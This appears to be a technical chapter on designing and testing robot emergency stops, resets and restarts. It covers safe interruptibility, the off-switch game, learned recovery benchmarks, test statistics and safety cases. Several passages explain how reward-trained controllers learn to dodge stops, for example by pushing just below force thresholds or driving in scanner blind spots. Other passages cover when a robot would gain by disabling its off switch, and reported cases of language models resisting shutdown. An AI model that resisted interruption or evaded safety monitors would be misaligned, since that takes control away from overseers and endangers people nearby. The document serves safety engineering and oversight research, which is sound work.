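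Retry limits in separate modules also multiply. If the grasping module tries three times, the task planner calls that module three times and the fleet software restarts the task three times, the gripper closes 27 times. If each attempt has a 5% chance of causing harm, the overall chance is 75%. One counter for the whole machine avoids this. It should keep its count through a power cycle and return to zero only after an inspection or a long stretch of normal work. If a single successful movement resets it, an intermittent fault can keep the machine retrying all day.

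*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* gives further reasons to limit automatic recovery, including wear, delay and the burden on staff. Staff who return to the same robot for the fifth time in a shift also inspect it less carefully.

### When resetting becomes a reflex

Critics of manual resets argue that people soon press the button without looking, and there is good evidence for this. One operator of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, testified that she had become insensitive to malfunctions because so many things stopped the machine. A therapist at another clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. Pressing P to proceed was the right response nearly every time. The critics conclude that a manual reset adds delay but little protection, so the machine may as well restart itself.

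The first part of the argument is largely right. In the hospital with 100 robot stops a day, automatic restart would set a robot moving while it is up against a person about once every ten days. If staff reset the robots instead, but do so out of habit and overlook half of these cases, it would still happen about once every 20 days. Preventing one such restart every 20 days is a small benefit for ten hours of staff time a day.

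The robot should restart itself only after stops that don't need a person's attention. If 90 of the 100 daily stops are pauses for passers-by, and the robot's sensors can establish that they have gone, it can resume from those stops without help. Staff then deal only with the ten stops a day that have unusual causes, which takes one hour instead of ten.

The controller can also block a reset that conflicts with its sensor readings. If a sensor under the chassis detects an object, the reset button should not work, however many times someone presses it. If such a sensor detected nine in ten of the cases that a careless person overlooks, the interval between restarts against a person would grow from 20 days to 200. This calculation assumes that the sensor and the person fail independently, which is too optimistic if both miss objects in the same dark corner.

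The position of the reset button also matters. Putting it beside the place where people get caught makes staff look there before restarting, though this is safe only if the machine can't reach them at the button. If the button is in the control room, they are more likely to press it by reflex. In a large cell, the controller can require somebody to press a first button at the back, walk out, and press a second at the gate within 30 seconds, which is hard to do without passing through the space that needs checking. A question on a screen works less well, because people learn to click "yes" as fast as they learned to press P.

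To check whether staff are resetting the robot by reflex, managers can compare the time of each stop with the time of its reset. If a proper look around the robot takes 20 seconds and most resets come after three seconds, most are being made without a proper look. Disciplining the staff is seldom the remedy. The European Union requires control systems to be designed so that reasonably foreseeable human errors do not lead to hazardous situations, and reflexive key presses have been foreseeable since the Therac-25.

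## Learned controllers that are rewarded for finishing the task

A trained controller learns its behaviour from examples or by trial and error, not from hand-written rules. In reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method, designers define a reward, a number that the robot receives after each action. A training program then adjusts the controller to collect as much reward as possible. Researchers call the resulting rule for choosing actions a policy. If the reward comes only from finishing the task, every stop delays or prevents that reward, so training favours behaviour that makes stops rarer or shorter.

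A controller can learn to avoid being stopped without any wish to survive. Suppose the hospital robot earns 1 point per delivery, and the training program reduces this by 1% for every second of delay to encourage speed. A 60-second protective stop cuts the reward to 0.99⁶⁰, or about 0.55. If the robot can get past somebody's leg by pushing with a force just below the contact monitor's threshold, it avoids the loss. Training then reinforces the pushing, although nobody intended it and nothing in the software represents the stop as a threat.

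### How interruptions bias what a robot learns

People can also bias what a robot learns by stopping it for good reasons. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. If nobody interferes, it should learn to go out. But it rains half the time, and then a person has to switch the robot off and carry it in, so it receives no reward. The average reward for going out falls to 0.5, less than for sorting, and the robot learns to stay indoors. Similarly, a hospital robot might learn to avoid the ward whose nurses most often press its stop button.

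Deleting the interrupted runs from the training data is also likely to introduce a bias. If staff always stop the robot just before it hits a bed, the remaining runs include only the trips on which it passed safely, so the route looks better than it is.

Orseau and Armstrong instead treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour. While interrupted, the robot follows a separate interruption policy, such as standing still or stepping back from an edge. Its probability of taking action *a* is

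P(*a*) = θ*I* × π_INT(*a*) + (1 − θ*I*) × π(*a*)

Here π is the learned policy and π_INT is the interruption policy. *I* is 1 when the situation calls for an interruption and 0 otherwise, and θ is the probability that the interruption then takes effect. A learned policy is safely interruptible if θ can rise to 1 over time while the policy still approaches the choices that would be best if nobody ever interrupted the robot again. This must hold for every rule about when to interrupt and every interruption policy.

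### Two learning rules, one of which needs a correction

Whether a robot meets this definition depends on how its learning rule values the next step. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard rules, both keep a table of values Q(*s*, *a*) for each action *a* in each state *s*. After an action that brings reward *r* and leads to state *s*′, they move the old value towards a new estimate:

Q-learning: *r* + γ × (the highest Q(*s*′, *a*′) of any action *a*′)

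Sarsa: *r* + γ × Q(*s*′, *a*′), where *a*′ is the action the robot actually takes next

The factor γ, which is below 1, reduces the value of later rewards. Suppose γ is 0.9 and each choice in the warehouse counts as a separate job. Going outside earns nothing, but then carrying a box in earns 1. Q-learning uses the best next action even if the operator has just forced a shutdown, so it values going outside at 0.9. Sarsa uses the action actually taken, which in half the cases is the forced shutdown, worth 0, so it values going outside at 0.45 on average. Sorting is worth 0.6, so the robot trained with Q-learning goes outside and the one trained with Sarsa stays in.

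Sarsa needs a small correction so that, when an operator interrupts the robot, the update uses an action drawn from the robot's own learned policy instead of the forced one. Orseau and Armstrong prove that both Q-learning and the corrected Sarsa are then safely interruptible, provided the robot can get from any state to any other and keeps trying every action. They leave open whether policy-search methods, which adjust the controller directly, can also be made safely interruptible. Engineers often use these methods to train walking robots.

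The proofs also require θ to stay below 1 during learning, because a robot that people always interrupt in some situation never learns what would have happened next. One permitted schedule is θ = 1 − 1/ln *t*, where *t* is the number of time steps. After a million steps, there would still be a 7% chance at any given step that a demand to stop had no effect. That may be acceptable for routine interventions in training, but not for an emergency stop.

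A safely interruptible robot also learns nothing from being stopped. The warehouse robot keeps going out in the rain, and a robot stopped just before it ran over a foot will approach the next foot in the same way. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the reward is already correct, so the designers have to include a penalty for running over feet. Planned stops are also a problem. A robot that is switched off at 2 a.m. every night should put down its load beforehand, but a policy that ignores future interruptions may pick up a tray at 1:59. Orseau and Armstrong suggest that planned stops may need a completely different solution.

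Many robots no longer learn after they leave the factory, so stops in service cannot directly change their behaviour. The bias returns if the manufacturer trains the next version on records from service.

### The off-switch game

Safe interruptibility keeps stops from distorting what a robot learns. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) instead ask when a robot that calculates the consequences of its actions would do better by leaving its off switch working. Their robot aims to benefit a human but is unsure how much a planned action is worth to her, compared with a value of 0 for being off. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off.

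Suppose a porter has just freed the hospital robot from the door frame. The robot calculates a 70% chance that driving on is worth +2, because the medicines arrive, and a 30% chance that it is worth −3, because the porter's hand is still in the way. Acting at once yields

0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.5

If the robot waits for a perfect judge, she blocks every bad restart and allows every good one:

0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 0 = 1.4

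If she errs one time in ten in either direction, waiting is still worth far more than acting:

0.7 × 0.9 × 2 − 0.3 × 0.1 × 3 = 1.17

She would have to be wrong about 39% of the time before acting at once became the better choice. In general, the advantage of waiting is

Δ = E[π_H(*U*) × *U*] − max(E[*U*], 0)

where *U* is the value of the action to the human, π_H(*U*) the probability that she allows it, and E the average over everything the robot considers possible. Here Δ is 0.9 with the perfect judge and 0.67 with the one who errs. For a rational human Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot considers both good and bad outcomes possible.

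The advantage of waiting comes entirely from the information in the operator's decision. If she approves every restart by reflex, waiting is worth 0.5, the same as acting, and Δ is zero. If she decides by tossing a coin, waiting is worth only 0.25.

### Where the argument fails

The more certain the robot is that its action is good, the less it gains from waiting. The table uses the same values of +2 and −3.

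| Robot's estimate that the action is good | Act at once | Wait for a perfect judge | Wait for a judge who errs one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| 70% | 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.17 |
| 90% | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.59 |
| 99% | 1.95 | 1.98 | 1.78 |
| 100% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 |

When the robot's estimate is above about 93%, and is correct, acting at once beats waiting for the judge who errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not offer the child an off switch. But if the robot calculates 99% when the true figure is 70%, it acts and gets 0.5 on average, when waiting would have brought 1.17. The robot cannot detect the mistake from its own calculation, which starts from the wrong figure.

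A fixed completion reward produces this kind of false certainty. It values every delivery equally and does not account for the porter's hand, so a person who blocks a restart can only lower the robot's score. Uncertainty about the reward would help, but ordinary reinforcement learning does not represent it.

Too much uncertainty makes a robot useless, because it has no basis for choosing which action to propose. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes a fine balance between the robot's uncertainty and the human's reliability.

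The game also leaves out several features of a real stoppage. Waiting carries no penalty in the game, but on a rail crossing the delay alone could outweigh the 0.67 gained from asking. The robot makes only one decision, and the human is its only source of information about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if the robot had another source, it might do better by disabling the switch, gathering the information and then deciding for itself.

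### Robots that notice a failure and try again

Other robots learn mainly by imitation. A vision-language-action model is trained on recordings of people carrying out tasks, and it turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Most of the recordings show successes, so they seldom include a fallen cup or a half-open drawer. If the gripper misses a bowl it was meant to put on a plate, the robot may still move the empty gripper to the plate and open it there.

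Learned recovery trains a robot to return to a state from which it can continue. For example, *FLARE* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) adds disturbances and correcting movements to recordings of successful attempts, so that the robot learns to try again from an unexpected position. The goal of the training is still to finish the task.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-RECOVER*, tested how well existing models cope without such training. They collected 2,178 scenes in which simulated robot arms had failed, and started six models from those scenes. A model called OpenVLA-OFT completed 97.1% of the tasks from a normal start but only 20.8% after a failure. Its success depended heavily on what recovery required:

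| What the robot has to do | Success of OpenVLA-OFT, by group of tasks |
|---|---|
| Repeat the same action | 39–57% |
| Adapt the action, such as gripping from another side | 12–42% |
| Restore the object first, such as retrieving a displaced bowl | 9–25% |
| Clear away something else that blocks the task | 0–9% |

In seven of the 16 categories behind this table, the published figures are identical to another model's, so the exact values should be treated with some caution. However, the decline with difficulty appears across the models.

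Repeated attempts can make the scene worse. In one example, a bowl blocks the way to a wine bottle. The robot should move the bowl aside, but it keeps reaching for the bottle and pushes the bowl into a worse position. In the largest group of tasks, average success was 26.2% when the robot started from states before the failure and 0.3% when it started from states after it.

Training on 3,184 human demonstrations of recovery raised OpenVLA-OFT's success rate after a failure only a little, from 20.8% to 25.4%. Its success rate from a normal start fell slightly, to 96.6%. Giving the model earlier images from the same run raised its recovery rate to 26.8%.

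Robots also recovered more often when the models output shorter sequences of movements. The robot carries out each sequence before new images can influence its movements. At 20 movements a second, a sequence of 32 lasts 1.6 seconds and one of four lasts 0.2 seconds. Before a restart, the stop has to erase any unfinished sequence, along with all other old commands.

Physical robots have similar difficulties. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) tested four models on a low-cost arm. The best model recovered without help in 31% of the cases where it had a chance to, and the worst in 3%. One model, ACT, completed none of its colour-sorting runs and got stuck repeating movements in 19 of them.

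### A monitor that asks for help

*Recova* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gets much better results by separating recovery from the task. One policy performs the task, and another carries out short recovery instructions such as "push the stuck ring down". A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, monitors progress through four cameras and determines when to switch policies. Before a new attempt, it compares the scene with pictures taken at the start to check whether the task can continue.

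The robot gets one recovery attempt of at most 50 seconds. If the attempt fails, or if the robot has no suitable skill, a person demonstrates what to do, and the demonstration becomes training data. After two interventions in a row, a person demonstrates the whole task.

The researchers tested two-armed robots on four tasks: packing a pencil box, stacking rings, drawing mahjong tiles, and discarding mahjong tiles. Each version of the system had 20 trials per task, or 80 in all.

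| Version | Successful trials | Mean success |
|---|---|---|
| Original task policy | 19 of 80 | 23.8% |
| After further training on its own successes and human demonstrations | 62 of 80 | 77.5% |
| With recovery skills as well | 70 of 80 | 87.5% |

Most of the improvement came from the further training. The recovery skills added eight successes, but with so few trials, chance could explain part of that difference. On the tile-drawing task, people took over in seven of eight runs in the first round of data collection and in none of seven in the fourth. But even if people still had to take over in one run out of three, there would be a 6% chance of seeing no takeovers in seven runs.

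The monitor is too slow to protect people. It checks for problems every ten seconds and typically takes another 4.5 seconds to respond, while the task policy keeps moving the arms. A failure just after one check could therefore go uncorrected for about 14 seconds. A faster monitor could still miss a hand hidden behind a box.

In *FailSafe* (2025), a vision-language model takes control every ten steps to look for a failure and outputs a correction if it finds one. In simulation, this raised the success rates of two already strong policies by 8 and 4 percentage points. Such detectors need many examples of failure, which *Guardian* (Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) produces by disturbing successful runs.

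### What the retries may cost

Neither *Recova* nor *LIBERO-RECOVER* measured harm during retries. The *Recova* trials counted successes and human interventions. The rules for the mahjong tasks required the other tiles to be undisturbed at the end, so a trial would fail if the arm toppled a row, but not if it pressed too hard along the way. The simulated tests scored task completion and described extra collisions only through examples.

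A success rate alone therefore can't show whether a robot recovers carefully. Suppose the hospital robot is stuck against a drip stand, and an on-time delivery earns 1 point. Pushing again completes 80% of such deliveries on time but pulls out a patient's drip in 1%. Calling a porter completes all of them, but so late that each earns only 0.6 points. If harm doesn't count, pushing averages 0.8 points, so training favours it. Calling the porter scores higher only if the designers deduct more than 20 points for each drip the robot pulls out.

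To apply that deduction, the training program has to detect the harm. The robot's camera may not show the patient's arm, and the simulation may not include a patient. Researchers could at least record the peak contact force, damaged objects and collisions for every retry, including successful ones. Limiting the number of retries also helps, as long as the learned policy cannot reset the count.

### Why the stop should act outside the learned part

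In tests, some language models, including one controlling a robot dog, have sometimes interfered with attempts to shut them down. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports this behaviour in several of thirteen models tested. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* attributes it to ambiguous instructions. Clearer instructions have eliminated the behaviour in some tests and reduced it in others.

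A robot's stop should work whether its learned controller was given a badly chosen reward or an ambiguous instruction. Either can defeat a stop that the controller has to carry out. Contactors can disconnect the motors without any action by the controller, and engineers can calculate their reliability without knowing how it was trained. The learned policy should also be unable to change the stop's thresholds, clear its latch or alter the record of failed restarts.

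Other limits can work in the same way. Kojima and colleagues list caps on speed and torque, virtual fences around permitted areas, and joints with built-in springs that absorb shocks. A learned controller may command any speed, but a separate limiter passes on only safe speeds. These limits matter most in homes and cafés, where people are always close by and an emergency stop may come too late to prevent contact.

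Training can still reward a policy for avoiding an external stop. The policy can learn to push just below the force threshold or drive in the laser scanner's blind spot because it finishes more deliveries that way. Designers can look for this with a force sensor whose readings neither the policy nor the reward uses. If many contacts fall just below the threshold and hardly any above it, the policy has probably learned to avoid triggering the stop.

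Keeping the stop function separate from the learned controller is much harder for a humanoid, because its active safe state depends on a balance controller, which is often a learned policy. If it is, the external switch can command a stop, but the learned policy has to carry it out.

A Simplex architecture is a partial solution. Its fallback is a separate policy that can only make the robot stand still or kneel, and that earns no reward for the robot's work. The manufacturer fixes this policy before release, and the policy runs on its own computer with its own sensors. In Orseau and Armstrong's terms, it is the interruption policy.

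The task policy still determines the robot's state when the balance policy takes over. A reward for speed favours fast walking, which makes stopping harder. An external speed cap helps, but nobody can derive a safe cap for every posture, load and floor from the learned policy. A learned stop monitor would add another component without a guaranteed failure rate.

If the balance policy fails during the stop, the robot falls whether or not the power goes off, and only distance still protects people nearby. A humanoid 1.3 metres tall that falls without bending reaches about 1.3 metres from its feet, and further if its arms are stretched out or it is still moving forward.

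## Testing the stop, the rescue and the restart

A test of a stoppage should run until the machine is working again, because several of the most dangerous faults appear only when it moves again. The hospital robot may stop correctly at the door frame, then lurch towards the porter who frees it, move when he presses reset, or set off with a stored position that is 7 metres wrong. A test that ends when the robot stops would miss all of these faults, because it covers only the first three of the seven stages of a stoppage.

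Ding and colleagues planned eight test scenarios for their humanoid cell, with 20 to 30 trials of each. In three of them, a person or the robot interrupts the light curtain while the robot is walking, picking up the cube or putting it down. Two use the emergency stop, and the rest deal with a lost connection, needless stops, and repeated resets and restarts. Apart from timing measurements, the results published so far cover only the lost connection. The robot came to a standstill in all twelve of those trials. The restart tests are left for a follow-up study. Restarting may prove harder, because a stop in the middle of a grasp can leave the cube in an unknown position.

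### The procedure

1. List the faults. The machine's own stop records and its risk assessment are good starting points. The list should include human mistakes, such as pressing reset too early.
2. List the states in which each fault may strike. The hospital robot may be in a level corridor, on a ramp, in a lift doorway or half unloaded. It may also be standing in a latched stop already, or have just come out of one.
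3. Write a pass condition for every stage, with a number and a unit, before the first trial. Testers who choose the limit afterwards tend to choose one that the machine has met.
4. Inject the fault while the machine does its normal work, and confirm that the fault really occurred.
5. Free the machine as its users would, including the quick and careless ways.
6. Press reset and wait at least a minute. Nothing should move, and some programs start only after a delay.
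7. Give a start command and follow the machine until it has finished its next task. A wrong position may not show until the first corner.

Testing every fault in every state takes a long time. Twelve faults in six states make 72 combinations, and at 30 ten-minute trials per combination, one tester would need 360 hours, or nine working weeks. Most teams therefore run the full set in simulation and choose a smaller one for the real machine. The smaller set should include some cases in which a second fault occurs before the machine has recovered from the first, such as a radio link that fails between the reset and the start command. Designers easily overlook these cases because they tend to think about one fault at a time.

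### Eight tests for the delivery robot

The limits below are examples for the 40 kg hospital robot. A manufacturer would derive its own from a risk assessment.

| Test | What to measure | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Left wheel wedged under a door frame | Time until the drive force is zero; jump when the porter frees the wheel | 0.6 s; 2 cm |
| Radio link lost at 0.8 m/s, with three old commands waiting in the network | Distance travelled after the last heartbeat; old commands carried out after reconnection | 60 cm; none |
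| Power cut and restored during a latched stop on a five-degree ramp | Movement; state after the power returns | 1 cm; still latched |
| Robot lifted and put down 7 metres away | Distance driven before it has found its position; position error when it starts | 0 m; 10 cm |
| Dummy leg under the chassis | Movement in either direction; number of resets accepted | 1 cm; none |
| Reset pressed ten times with the wheel still wedged | Number of resets accepted; drive force | None; 0 N |
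| Start command held on before, during and after the reset | Movement in the minute after the reset | None |
| Pharmacy cancels the delivery during the stop | Distance driven towards the ward after reset and start | 0 m |

The 60 cm allowed in the lost-link test covers 24 cm of travel before the watchdog reacts and 32 cm of braking at 1 m/s², with 4 cm to spare. The jump in the first test depends on how long the robot has been pushing, because some controllers build up force while the robot is blocked. The tester should therefore free the wheel after one second in some trials and after five minutes in others.

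Floor marks and an overhead camera are better than the robot's own log for measuring its movement, because the fault being tested may be a wrong position estimate. The dummy leg needs a force sensor inside, because a robot that moves only 1 cm can still press hard on it.

A test can also pass because the fault never happened. If the robot has two radio networks and the tester switches off only one, the robot stays connected through the other and correctly keeps driving, and the test is recorded as a success. Ding and colleagues cut the connection in four ways: switching off the wireless access point, disconnecting an antenna, unplugging the cable behind the access point, and stopping the safety controller. Each method breaks a different part of the link, so using all four tests more than repeating one would.

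### Fault injection in simulation, on the bench and in the field

In simulation, a tester can inject a fault by changing a number, so that a wheel's friction drops to zero, a distance sensor freezes at its last reading, or a message arrives three seconds late. MITRE's *Advancing the Use of Simulation in ADS Safety Assurance* (2024) notes that simulated tests of automated driving endanger nobody, run faster than real time, and can include scenarios too risky to stage on a road. For the hospital robot, a team could simulate wedging the wheel 10,000 times overnight, varying the angle, speed and battery charge, and look for the combinations in which the robot jumps furthest on release.

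Simulation results are only as good as the model. The household-robot simulator of Nguyen and colleagues can't show whether a brake would have held the falling arm. Contact is particularly hard to model, and most rescues involve it, such as a tyre scraping along steel, a bent bracket springing back or a hand pulling at an angle. University of York guidance on testing highly automated driving calls for evidence that a simulation is realistic before its results replace road tests. A team might repeat 20 physical releases in the simulator to check it. If the real robot jumps 9 cm on average and the simulated one 3 cm, the 10,000 simulated releases may still show which angle is worst, but not whether the robot meets the 2 cm limit.

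A bench test runs the real computer, motors and brakes in partly artificial surroundings. The robot might stand with its wheels on rollers, with a clamp in place of the door frame. The tester can pull out a cable, short-circuit a sensor, fill the computer's memory or freeze a program. Simulations usually leave out these faults because they arise in the computer rather than in the robot's motion. A bench test with a full memory could have exposed the restart loop that stranded the Mars rover Spirit. But the bench has no doors, slope or porter, and a test with artificial laser measurements reveals little about how well the real scanner detects a black trouser leg.

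Field tests can reveal problems that nobody thought to model. A test in a hospital may show that porters free the robot by kicking it, or that the reset button is out of reach when the robot stands against a wall. York's guidance says that simulation and similar methods suit known triggering conditions but are weak evidence against unknown ones, so some tests with a real vehicle will always be necessary. However, field trials are slow and hard to repeat exactly, and the team can't put a real person's leg under the wheel.

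The three methods work best in sequence. Simulation finds the worst cases, bench tests measure them on real hardware, and field trials show whether people behave as the tests assumed. Any surprise in the field should become a new case in the simulator.

### A robot whose builders tested recovery first

In *Taking Recoveries to Task*, Banerjee, Daruna and colleagues (2020) developed most of a robot's recovery behaviour by running the real robot until something went wrong. At a 2019 competition, their robot, a wheeled base with one arm, had 45 minutes to assemble kits of parts without human help, and incomplete kits scored nothing. It had to pick parts from tables and bins and push a gear into a simulated milling machine.

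The team first wrote the task as if every step would succeed. Whenever an unfamiliar error occurred during a run, the program stopped and recorded where in the task it was. The team then wrote a recovery for that error and ran the task again. By the competition they had 18 recovery strategies, many with several variants. For instance, if the robot failed three times in a row to plan a grasp, it raised its arm a short distance. If that did not help, it moved its base.

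The right place to resume depended on the error. The 18 strategies variously had the robot repeat the failed step, go back one step, restart a larger part of the task, skip ahead because the recovery had already done the failed step, or give up. A tester therefore has to check where the robot resumes as well as how it moves. For example, if a nurse has taken the medicines out during the stop, a hospital robot that resumes at "unload" will wait for someone to unload a compartment that is already empty.

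Between two runs, the team found that the hole in the milling machine was a few millimetres smaller than the one they had practised with. This difference caused a new fault, even though the robot had not changed. The robot now sometimes judged that the gear was in when it was not. The team had 45 minutes to correct and test the recovery, and went on to win.

Banerjee and colleagues concluded that simulation alone would probably not have made the robot as robust, but this is a judgement from experience, as they did not build a simulation-only version to compare. They also acknowledge that their recovery system cannot handle failures that happen during a recovery, and that its rules are hard to verify formally. Running a machine until it fails is a sensible way to find faults when the worst outcome is a dropped gear, but it is unsuitable for a machine that could crush someone, at least until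 simulation and bench tests have removed the foreseeable faults.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a robot fails a test with probability *p* each time. It will pass *n* independent trials in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that probability falls to 5%:

*p*_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For large *n* this is close to 3/*n*. If the true failure rate were higher than *p*_max, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* tests would be less than 5%.

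| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

So the humanoid's twelve stops are consistent with a failure rate of up to 22%. For any one of the four ways of cutting the link, each tested three times, the upper bound is 63%. Even the full 30 trials planned per scenario could not rule out a failure rate of one in eleven.

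Whether a 1% failure rate is good enough depends on how often the situation occurs. In the hospital with ten stops a day that need a person's attention, it would mean one bad restart every ten days. The team would need about 11,000 trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that bad restarts happen less than once a year. At ten minutes each, those trials would be nearly a year's work for one tester.

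If one trial fails, the team needs 473 trials instead of about 300 to show a failure rate below 1%. Correcting the fault does not by itself let the team strike the failure from the record and keep the other 299 successes, because those trials tested a different version of the machine. They still count only if the team can explain why the correction could not have affected their results.

The formula also assumes independent trials. Running the same case 300 times in a deterministic simulation counts as one trial. Three hundred physical trials on one afternoon, with one robot, one floor and one tester who has learned where to stand, count as more than one independent trial but fewer than 300. The team also can't simply add up trials of different faults. Three hundred clean trials spread evenly over the eight tests in the table give a bound of about 8% for each test. They support a 1% figure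 for the robot's stops in general only if the mix of faults matches the mix in service, where wedged wheels may be a hundred times as common as legs under the chassis.

### The haircutting robot of October 2026

The fault-free trials in *TeleHairing* (Huang, Vilkki and colleagues, 7 October 2026) need careful counting. Huang, Vilkki and colleagues mounted a hair clipper on an industrial robot arm and had people steer it around a mannequin's head. The operator moves a smartphone in front of a printed marker. Software works out the phone's position from the camera image, and the arm copies each change. If the camera loses sight of the marker, the arm has no position to follow.

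The phone may have moved by the time the marker reappears. If the arm went straight to the corresponding position, it could drive the clipper into the head. After an interruption longer than a set threshold, the software therefore performs a "rebase", which takes the phone's new position as the starting point and lets the arm continue from where it is.

The researchers deliberately covered the marker in five trials, which produced 23 interruptions lasting between 0.43 and 5.47 seconds. The tool drifted 6.47 mm on average while the marker was out of sight. The first commanded step afterwards averaged 0.64 mm, and none of the restarts began with a large jump. In a separate trial, the arm went into a protective stop and, as it should, stayed there until somebody cleared the stop by hand at the control panel and reinitialised the system.

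The 23 interruptions came from five trials, and everything that stayed the same within a trial, such as the set-up and the lighting, could have affected all its interruptions alike. Counting only the trials, the upper bound on the rate of dangerous jumps is 45%. It would be 12% if the interruptions were independent. For the protective stop, which had one trial, the bound is 95%. The researchers say that the results do not validate a safety boundary or guarantee safety near a head, and they report the protective stop only as an observation.

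The average drift during the interruption was ten times the average first step after it, so the more worrying movement happened while the arm was supposed to be holding still. If the clipper were 5 mm from the scalp, a 6.5 mm drift toward the scalp would bring them into contact. The clipper's on/off command is separate from the arm's, so a test for use on people would also have to check whether the blades stop when the arm does.

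In the same study, with an operator in Hong Kong and the robot in Finland, the arm fell up to 22 cm behind its commands on average, almost entirely at the end of the run. The operator pulled the phone back quickly, but the arm could move at only 5 cm per second, and the recording stopped before it caught up, which would have taken another four and a half seconds. This suggests a harder test, in which the tester covers the marker during such a rapid withdrawal, when command and arm are furthest apart, and keeps recording until the arm is still. Testers should also run separate trials of interruptions just below the rebase threshold, because there the software connects the new phone position to the old reference.

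### A safety case for a recovery action

When running 11,000 trials is not feasible, test results have to be part of a wider argument, which engineers call a safety case. A safety case consists of claims about the system, evidence, and arguments for why the evidence supports the claims. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote safety case templates for autonomous systems that contain learned components, in work commissioned by the British defence laboratory Dstl.

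A top claim such as "the system is adequately safe" is too vague to test, so the writer has to make it more precise and then divide it into smaller claims until evidence can settle each one. Take the hospital robot's habit of resuming by itself after pausing for a passer-by. The precise claim might be that it starts up against a person less than once in 100,000 pauses. Four smaller claims could support it:

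- The robot resumes by itself only if it has touched nothing and its wheels have not slipped.
- Its scanner detects anyone standing, sitting or lying within a metre.
- If the main computer crashes during the pause, the brakes stay closed.
- After three pauses in ten minutes at the same place, the stop latches and a person has to come.

The evidence for the spring-applied brakes can be a circuit diagram and a few bench tests. A case saves work here, because establishing what a spring does doesn't take thousands of trials. The scanner claim needs far more evidence. The writer also has to justify why the four claims together are enough, which Bloomfield and colleagues call a side claim. This side claim would fail at first, because none of the four claims covers a person who steps up to the robot between the last scan and the first movement.

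When using the templates, the writer also lists defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might not hold. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to believe the opposite, such as a service log entry recording that a robot resumed and pushed a visitor's walking frame. An *undercutting* defeater only weakens the support for the claim, for instance because every dummy in the scanner tests wore light-coloured clothes. The writer answers each defeater with new evidence, a design change or a narrower claim. Researchers are still working out how to turn the remaining doubts into a single confidence figure, according to Bloomfield and colleagues, and in practice assessors often express their confidence in words.

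A safety case can also mislead. The people who write it usually want the machine approved, and a tidy diagram of claims looks convincing even when only five trials support it. Asking someone outside the project to write the defeaters (reasons a claim might be false) reduces this risk.

### Validation rules for machines

Ding and colleagues name ISO 13849-2 as the standard for validating the safety controls of factory machines. It combines analysis with tests and lists typical faults for mechanical, hydraulic, pneumatic and electrical parts. For each listed fault, the engineer either shows that the control still works with it present or justifies leaving it out. A short circuit between two wires, for example, can be left out if each runs in its own protected cable. People who did not design the control should carry out the validation.

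The method works well for a stop built from contactors and a light curtain, where the possible faults are few and well known. It is much less useful for a balancing controller or a learned recovery policy, because no comparable list of faults exists for either. The lists also cover only component faults, so the tester has to add human errors, such as a porter resetting the robot too early.

### What the UN rules demand of vehicle tests

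The UN's new rules for automated driving rely on simulation, track tests and road tests. The draft of a parallel Global Technical Regulation also requires periodic internal and external audits, according to a summary by the law firm Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must ensure that their test environments, including virtual ones, meet strict credibility criteria, according to UN News (2026). This is in line with York's point about realistic simulation.

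Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the paragraphs of Regulation No. 185 that deal with coverage, meaning how completely the tests represent the situations a vehicle will meet. Foretellix sells software for measuring coverage, so it has an interest in making the demands look strict. In the quoted text, the manufacturer's scenarios must include failure situations and some in which the vehicle has to start a fallback. Assessors then check whether simulation, track and road tests together cover enough to support the safety case, so one kind of test can fill a gap left by another. Coverage applies to what the vehicle did in the tests as well as to the scenarios it was given. For example, a car that faced a sensor failure 500 times but always stopped in its lane has not shown that it can reach the roadside.

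Under amendments that GlobalAutoRegs summarises, the manufacturer is asked to describe how the system responds to failures, including fallback and redundancy. The paragraphs that Foretellix quotes don't cover what happens after the vehicle has stopped. A manufacturer could fill that gap in its safety case by treating the rescue and the restart as separate failure situations, with scenarios such as a firefighter opening the door, a tow truck lifting the front wheels, or a command to continue that arrives while somebody is under the car.

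Delivery robots are outside these vehicle categories for now. GlobalAutoRegs reports that expert groups working on the UN rules concluded that such robots may need a category in future.

### Drills with the people who would come

A rescue procedure written by engineers should be tested with the people who will have to use it. The drill should involve whoever is on duty when an accident is likely, which in a hospital may mean one porter and one nurse at 3 a.m. A drill with only the trained technician doesn't show whether those staff can carry out the rescue.

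A useful drill for the hospital robot is to place a weighted dummy with force sensors under the chassis and alert the staff only with the alarm. An observer records how long they take to press the emergency stop, where they stand, whether anybody tries to drive the robot backwards, and the highest force on the dummy before it is freed. The staff could pass if they press the emergency stop within 20 seconds, free the dummy within three minutes, and the force on it never increases. No real person should play the victim, and the observer needs a separate way to cut the power.

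Suppose four of five teams free the dummy in time, but three of them first roll the robot over the dummy's arm because the brake handle is on the wrong side. Moving the handle would help permanently, while retraining all the staff would help for only a few months. The drill also tests the machine, so it should take place while the manufacturer can still change the design.

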